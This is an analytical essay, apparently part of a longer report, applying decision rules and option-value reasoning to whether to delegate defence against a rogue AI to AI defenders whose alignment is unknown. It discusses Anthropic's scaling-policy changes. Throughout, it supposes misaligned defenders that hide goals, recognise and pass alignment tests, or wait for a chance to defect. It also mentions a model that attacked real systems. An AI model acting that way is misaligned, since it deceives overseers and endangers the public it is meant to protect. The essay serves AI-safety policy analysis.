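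If people treat both the attack and the defenders' alignment as unknown, their worst-case chance of survival is 50% without defenders and 45% with full delegation. Going without defenders is better by that comparison, but it would be worse if people alone could survive only 40% of attacks. Caution therefore doesn't determine the choice, since it is cautious both to refuse to arm an AI that might be disloyal and to refuse to face a rogue AI alone.

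*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes a less pessimistic rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. Each option's score is a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. With a 20% weight on the worst outcome, partial delegation scores 96.8, no delegation 95 and full delegation 94.5.

But someone has to choose the weight on the worst case, and in this table it works exactly like q. Fudenberg and Liang note that this weight can be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned, so people who adopt the rule to avoid estimating q still have to choose an equivalent number. The rule also ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes, so a defence that beats nine out of ten kinds of attacker could get the same score as one that beats only one.

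### Avoiding the largest regret

Savage thought Wald's rule too pessimistic. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, he suggested comparing each outcome with the best one achievable in the same circumstances. The shortfall is called regret, and under the minimax regret rule, people choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets in the table are 4 points for no delegation, 3 for partial delegation and 18.5 for full delegation, so people following this rule would choose partial delegation.

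The argument for minimax regret is that a policy shouldn't count as bad because of harm that no policy could have prevented. Unlike maximin, minimax regret also counts missed opportunities, such as the 4 points of survival that people would give up by refusing the help of loyal defenders.

Climate researchers have also used the rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 models, using expected values for the uncertain numbers within each model and minimax regret for the question of which model is right. The table above takes the same approach, giving a probability for an attack but none for misalignment.

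Savage also reinterpreted the rule as a way for people who disagree to reach a compromise. Each member of a group uses their own probabilities to estimate how much worse each policy is than the best one, and the group picks the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall. Suppose one official puts q at 5% and another puts it at 50%. The optimist prefers full delegation, but thinks partial delegation is only 0.2 points worse and no delegation nearly 3 points worse. The pessimist thinks partial delegation is as good as no delegation, and full delegation is 7 points worse. The group would therefore choose partial delegation, which neither official has much reason to object to.

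Savage called the group version "flagrantly undemocratic", because one person's opinion counts as much as an opinion held by a hundred. Members can also gain by exaggerating. For example, a company that sells AI defenders would have a motive to insist that q is close to zero.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the more basic objection that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Savage compared this to a shopper who, on hearing that the butcher has geese, buys a duck instead of a chicken. Suppose partial delegation gave a 91.5% chance of survival with misaligned defenders instead of 92%. Its largest regret would be 3.5 points, still below the 4 points for no delegation. If a law then banned full delegation, the best result with aligned defenders would fall from 99% to 98%, so the largest regret for no delegation would fall to 3 points. People would switch to no delegation,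 although the law removed only an option they had already rejected.

This is a serious fault in a rule for finding the best policy, and it lets people manipulate the decision by adding an extreme proposal. Savage accepted the point but replied that he knew of nobody who claimed the rule found the best policy. He defended it as a rule of thumb, and thought the behaviour less strange in a committee, where a new option can easily shift the compromise.

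### Using a range of probabilities

People may be confident that q is below 30% even if they can't defend a single value for it. Maximin doesn't use that knowledge, but Gilboa and Schmeidler developed a rule in the 1980s that does, in *Maxmin expected utility*. Under this rule, people calculate the expected value of each option for every probability they consider reasonable, then choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

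Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes two urns. One contains equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other contains them in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability can justify this, since black and white would both have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn. But the preference makes sense for someone who considers a range of probabilities and dislikes relying on a guess.

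If q lies between 1% and 30%, every policy that uses AI does worst at 30%. The chance of survival is then 96.2% with partial delegation, 95% with no delegation and 92.25% with full delegation. People who compare policies by their lowest chance of survival in this range therefore choose partial delegation. Unlike maximin, this rule responds to evidence, because people would switch to full delegation if tests brought the upper limit below 6%.

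*Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects this rule to a stricter one, under which people prefer one option to another only if it does at least as well for every probability in the range. With q between 1% and 30%, they can agree that partial delegation beats none, but not that it beats full delegation, which is better when q is below 6%. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule settles that choice by comparing the options at their least favourable probabilities.

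Its weakness is that the choice can depend entirely on the upper limit of the range. With the wider range of 5% to 50%, partial delegation and no delegation tie at 95%. Raising the upper limit to 51% would favour no delegation, but there is no evidence to distinguish 49% from 51%.

Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, notes that two people with the same evidence may use different probability ranges because one of them is more willing to bear uncertainty. An official who receives a range from an expert can't tell how much of it reflects the evidence and how much reflects the expert's temperament. Governments usually want experts to supply the facts and officials to decide how much danger is acceptable, but a range mixes the two. Evaluators who give a range for q should therefore explain why they chose its endpoints.

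### Testing a policy against many futures

Another approach, robust decision making, starts with policies rather than probabilities. People propose a strategy, use computers to test it against a huge number of possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the computation is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions. Lempert and Popper trace the method to RAND in the early 1990s, where they were studying climate change and eastern Europe's move to market economies while their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how imperfect computer models could help people prepare for the next war.

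In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, Helgeson (2018) illustrates a closely related method with Boston's water supply. Researchers set a target of a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any year, then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss it. Climate scientists then had to judge only whether the region was likely to become too dry, rather than forecast the weather in detail.

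People could treat AI defence in the same way by setting a minimum chance of survival, say 94%. With a 10% chance of attack, full delegation meets this target if q is at most 22%, and partial delegation meets it if q is at most two-thirds. Delegating nothing meets it at any value of q, but fails once the chance of attack exceeds 12%. Experts who disagree about whether q is 5% or 50% may still agree that it is below two-thirds.

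The method also encourages planners to invent better policies. If they see that full delegation fails when the defenders are disloyal and that no delegation fails when attacks are likely, they have good reason to design something in between.

Helgeson values such methods for helping people frame a decision well, but notes that they often lack a clear rule for choosing the best option. People can end up using the target as that rule without noticing. If they demanded a 96% chance of survival instead of 94%, delegating nothing would fail outright, and partial delegation would pass only if q were at most a third. Robust decision making is a good way to find out what a decision depends on, but people still have to choose how much danger to accept.

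### Do people have to act on some probability anyway?

Bayesians, who assign a single probability to each possibility, object to all these rules on the grounds that people have to choose something, and any choice makes sense only for some values of q. Anyone who chooses partial delegation from the table is acting like an expected-value maximiser who puts q between 6% and 50%, so Bayesians think they may as well state their estimate and defend it.

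Savage gives this reply a theoretical basis. He argues that if people can rank all their options consistently, and compare any two only on the cases where their results differ, their choices practically define a personal probability. Rules that violate these conditions lead to odd choices, such as that of the shopper who buys a duck.

Hill reports that critics of the alternatives, including the philosopher Adam Elga, also object to the results of using them for several decisions in a row. Suppose q could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, and people consider two defence programmes a month apart. The first raises the chance of survival by 3 points if the defenders are aligned and lowers it by 2 if they are misaligned. The second raises it by 3 points if they are misaligned and lowers it by 2 if they are aligned. Together, the programmes raise the chance of survival by 1 point whether or not the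 defenders are aligned. But the lowest expected value of each alone is −1.5 points, so people who apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to one programme at a time reject both. A Bayesian would accept at least one, whatever value of q they used.

The best answer to the Bayesians is that a choice can be consistent with a range of probabilities even when nobody has grounds to believe any one of them. Dominitz and Manski use the term "incredible certitude" for strong beliefs without a credible foundation, and think a precise starting probability often qualifies. An official who hears that q is 5% will choose full delegation, and one who hears that it is 7% will choose partial delegation. If nobody can tell 5% from 7%, the evidence is too weak to determine the choice, and a precise figure hides this. Hill cites an argument by Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Andrew Postlewaite that better treatment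 of weak evidence can make up for the sequences of bad choices. People can also avoid some of these mistakes by considering related decisions together.

A Bayesian who has no idea what q is cannot safely assign equal probabilities either, because q then depends on how the possibilities are divided. With two possibilities, aligned and misaligned, q is 50%, and partial delegation and no delegation tie. Counting "misaligned with a hidden goal" and "misaligned in some situations" separately raises q to two-thirds, which makes no delegation better. If the aligned defenders are instead divided into those loyal to their developer and those loyal to the public, q falls to one-third and partial delegation is better.

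Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no decision rule can be unaffected by how the possible states of nature are divided and also satisfy four other reasonable conditions. Maximin, for example, is unaffected by the division, but it treats two policies with the same worst outcome as equally good even if one is better in every other case.

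The Bayesians are right that people can't avoid the consequences of guessing wrong by refusing to guess, but a reasonable choice doesn't require a precise guess. In this example, partial delegation has the highest expected value, or ties for it, at nearly every q from 5% to 50%. The two sides' disagreement changes the decision only near the ends of that range.

### Precautionary arguments about AI

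Some people argue that society should restrict AI without waiting for agreement on how dangerous it is. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter places the burden of proof on developers, who it says should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable.

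*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) takes a more flexible approach, drawing on climate policy, financial regulation and public health. It recommends giving policymakers the means to act early and expand their response, adjusting rules quickly as conditions change, and setting risk thresholds that suit complex systems. These proposals fit AI defence well because many early measures help whatever the value of q. For example, an authority that could quickly isolate a data centre could use that power against a rogue AI or a disloyal defender.

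The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that if a precautionary principle forbids any action that might cause a catastrophe, and doing nothing might also cause one, the principle forbids every option. Maximin has the same problem. A strict burden of proof would rule out AI defenders until somebody showed that they were loyal, but it would also rule out relying on people alone until somebody showed that they could win.

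The objection is weaker against a pause in building AI than against a refusal to use AI defenders, because a successful pause would also prevent some attacks. If a pause cut the chance of attack from 10% to 2%, people would survive 99% of the time without AI defenders. Full delegation would then beat no delegation only if q were below about 4%, compared with 18% without the pause. A successful pause therefore strengthens the case for refusing to rely on AI defenders.

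Pausing the training of new systems will not remove a rogue AI that is already attacking. In the example, people would survive 50% of the time alone and 67.5% of the time with full delegation, even with q as high as 50%. Refusing the defenders' help would be the cautious choice only if people had evidence that the defenders were much less trustworthy than that. The attack itself might provide such evidence.

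## When is it worth waiting until alignment can be verified?

People may never regain power they give to a disloyal AI defender, but if they wait, they can still delegate later, when they may know more. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping such a choice open. It can be a good reason to wait, but only if a useful test of alignment is likely to arrive before most of the danger does.

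### Why waiting can be worth something

The idea comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Development is permanent, but people who leave the land wild this year can still develop it next year, when they may know more about what it is worth. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

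Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the option value as

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

Here A and B are the future values of developing the land and of preserving it, and E is the average over everything people might learn. The first term is the expected value of choosing after learning which is better, and the second is the expected value of choosing now. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion.

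Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year on the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100, so building it now brings an expected profit of $100. But a firm can wait a year and build only if the price rises. That plan is worth about $295 today, so a firm that invests as soon as it expects a profit gives up about $195.

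Fisher shows that the two theories are equivalent. In both, waiting is worth something only if people learn by waiting and can still act on what they learn.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985) calls this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. The assumption is only partly true of AI defenders. Researchers can improve interpretability without putting AI in charge of anything, but Anthropic discovered much of what it knows about Mythos 5's flaws because the model attacked real systems, so people who delegate nothing may learn more slowly.

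### What a test of alignment would be worth

In the earlier example with three policies, full delegation gives a 99% chance of survival if the defenders are aligned and 76.5% if they are misaligned. No delegation gives 95%. If q is 20%, the chance of survival under full delegation now is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.765, or 94.5%, so people who had to choose between the two today would choose not to delegate.

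With a perfect test, they would delegate only to aligned defenders. Their chance of survival would be 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 98.2%, which makes the option value 3.2 percentage points. They must then subtract w, the chance of survival they lose by going without defenders until the result arrives.

Waiting is easy to justify if the only options are full delegation and no delegation, because people who would otherwise refuse to delegate lose nothing by waiting for a result that might change their minds. But partial delegation gives 96.8% immediately, so waiting without defenders is better only if w is below 1.4 points.

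Going without defenders for the whole period would lose 3.2 points in expectation, because defenders add 4 points if they are loyal and there is an 80% chance that they are. If an attack is equally likely at any time, the expected loss from waiting, w, reaches 1.4 points after 44% of the period. For a period of one year, the test would have to arrive within about five months for waiting to be worthwhile.

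A real test would also make mistakes. The table assumes that all aligned defenders pass, but so do some misaligned ones. It shows how many more points the test gives than the best policy without a test, before subtracting w.

| Misaligned defenders that pass | Only full delegation or none possible | Partial delegation also possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
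| 50% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.1 |

If people can only delegate fully or not at all, the test has no value once misaligned defenders pass it more than about 86% of the time, because people would then be right to refuse even a defender that passed. Misaligned models that recognise tests could easily pass that often. If partial delegation is possible, a poor test still has a little value because a failure is a reason to remove the defender altogether.

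False alarms matter too. If a test that caught every misaligned defender also rejected a quarter of the aligned ones, people choosing between full delegation and none would lose 0.8 of the 3.2 points.

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) notes that some conclusions about option value change when people can act partially. Here, they can delegate partially to AI defenders while they wait. If a perfect test arrives halfway through the period, this gives them about a 97.5% chance of survival, compared with 96.6% if they wait without defenders and 96.8% if they keep partial delegation throughout. The plan depends on being able to remove the defenders if they fail the test.

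### Adopting a technology while learning about it

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology, such as generative AI, that could speed up growth in every industry but might prove disastrous. After a disaster, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it. Nobody knows at first whether it is dangerous, but each year without a disaster makes people more confident that it is safe. The best policy in this model is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and expand to others as confidence grows.

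Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster arrives after 20 years on average, so after 20 years without one, the chance of danger has fallen to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a more capable technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage if it goes wrong and because a short delay matters less when the benefits will keep growing for a long time.

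The first reason applies to AI defenders, but the second doesn't, because the model doesn't include attacks during the delay. In the model, waiting only postpones some income, whereas people waiting for a verified defender might lose everything. Years without incident are also weak evidence about a defender that is waiting for an opportunity to defect. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn equally fast however widely they use the technology, but acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the danger.

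Their analysis of companies is more useful here. Companies adopt the technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date and let other industries use it freely. A government could similarly allow AI defenders in ordinary offices years before allowing them in power stations.

### What people lose by waiting

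The most direct risk of waiting is that an attack comes before the test result. If attacks are equally likely throughout the year, waiting six months for a perfect test loses 1.6 points, which is over the 1.4-point limit. But if attackers are weak at first and only a quarter of the year's danger falls in those six months, the same wait loses 0.8 points and is worthwhile.

Forecasts of AI progress suggest that the danger could grow quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier. By November, its forecasters thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would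 probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development.

These judgements come from a small group and concern AI progress rather than attacks. But if they are even roughly right, a verification method that takes three years to develop may come too late. They support waiting for results due within months.

Defences also take time to build. Suppose a test takes four months and connecting the defenders to the networks they will protect takes another four. In the example, the loss is 2.1 points if one follows the other and 1.1 points if both happen at once, which is within the limit. But with the second approach, officials may find it hard to reject a defender that is already installed and ready to run.

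War could increase the downsides of waiting. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that time pressure and scarcity in civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of war between great powers could lead the parties to deploy AI before it is safe. A government with too few staff might give AI more information and authority. Leaders who believed that the first side to use powerful AI would win might build it into systems that are hard to change later, and the failures might not appear for years.

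Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper, and they offer good counterarguments. Leaders at war may become more cautious, because a weapon that fails could be devastating, and alignment may turn out to reduce performance only slightly. The argument also assumes that the parties can get highly capable AI. Still, it identifies a serious risk in any plan to wait. If people abandon the plan in a crisis, they may rely on a defender that they have neither verified nor prepared to restrain.

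### Waiting while rivals carry on

An AI developer that waits may be overtaken by others that don't. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it did not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped this promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

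Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on safety, and a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone.

In the February policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is if it is clearly ahead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is if all its main competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Neither case covers a close race against careless rivals, which is when a rogue AI may be most likely. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but a company in a close race has strong commercial reasons not to.

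Anthropic is right that pausing alone could backfire, although it said in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In the worked example, a perfect test would lose its whole advantage over partial delegation if holding back let careless rivals raise the chance of attack from 10% to about 18%. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them will wait.

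The risk of losing the lead in AI is also a weaker argument for delegating to AI defenders than for continuing to develop AI. A government can refuse to give AI defenders control of its networks while developers continue to improve and test them. It gives up some protection in the meantime, but it doesn't hand the lead to anyone.

By November, Anthropic had begun to slow down slightly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. But he now wants the industry to slow down enough to proceed safely.

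Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

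Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins to improve itself, which he considers optimistic, the pledge would add only 12 weeks in total.

Amodei fairly describes the two-week wait as an experiment and a first small step. But its option value depends on what Anthropic can learn in that time, and pre-release tests missed the problems with Mythos 5. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the danger either, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

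### Is verification getting closer?

Verification is improving in some respects. Developers now test for the flaws behind the 2026 incidents, and newer models do better on those tests. Outside evaluators have begun working at Anthropic with access like that of employees, which should make it harder for the company to overlook bad news. AI might also speed up alignment research, although people would then have to check work done by systems they do not yet trust.

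But the models are changing quickly too. Anthropic has struggled even to measure dangerous abilities, which should be easier than finding hidden goals. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer easily argue that there is little risk of them helping someone make weapons, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

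The company had a similar problem with its threshold for AI that can fully automate entry-level AI research. In February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

If verifying a model's alignment took a year, the newest verified model would always be at least a year old. It could still be worth using. In the example, a defender certain to be loyal would match partial delegation to a newer, unverified one if it gave people a 68% chance of surviving an attack. The strongest loyal defenders give them 90%. But 68% is harder to reach with an older model when the attacker is built from the latest one, especially if progress speeds up.

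Tests for known flaws are improving, but nobody knows when a reliable test for hidden goals will exist. People who decide to wait should set a deadline, because waiting without one is in practice a decision not to delegate. They should also agree in advance what result would justify delegating.

### Refusing can be irreversible too

Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting because people who preserve the land will still have it next year. But the OECD points out that in other decisions, both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be irreversible, as when people invest in a fishing fleet that has no other use.

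Delegating defense to AI and refusing to delegate can both end in a permanent catastrophe. In the example, this happens in 50 of 1,000 futures with no delegation, 55 with full delegation and 32 with partial delegation. The risk of a permanent mistake is therefore not enough to justify refusing to delegate.

Delegation can also be easier to undo than refusal. People can switch off loyal defenders unless they can no longer manage without them. But if nobody has connected the defenders or practised using them, people may be unable to start using them quickly when an attack comes.

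Once an attack has begun, waiting for a test can have almost no benefit. If q is 20% and misaligned defenders defect half the time, people survive 81% of attacks by delegating fully at once. A perfect test would raise this only to 82%, so it is not worth waiting for if the delay lowers survival by more than one percentage point. The gain is small because even misaligned defenders give people a 45% chance of survival, close to the 50% they would have alone.

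A test is worth much more with the treacherous defenders from the earlier example, which are misaligned in 60% of attacks. Without a test, people do best to fight alone, and they survive 50% of attacks. A perfect test would raise this to 66%. That gain could justify a considerable delay, but people under attack may have no time to run the test, so they need to run it beforehand.
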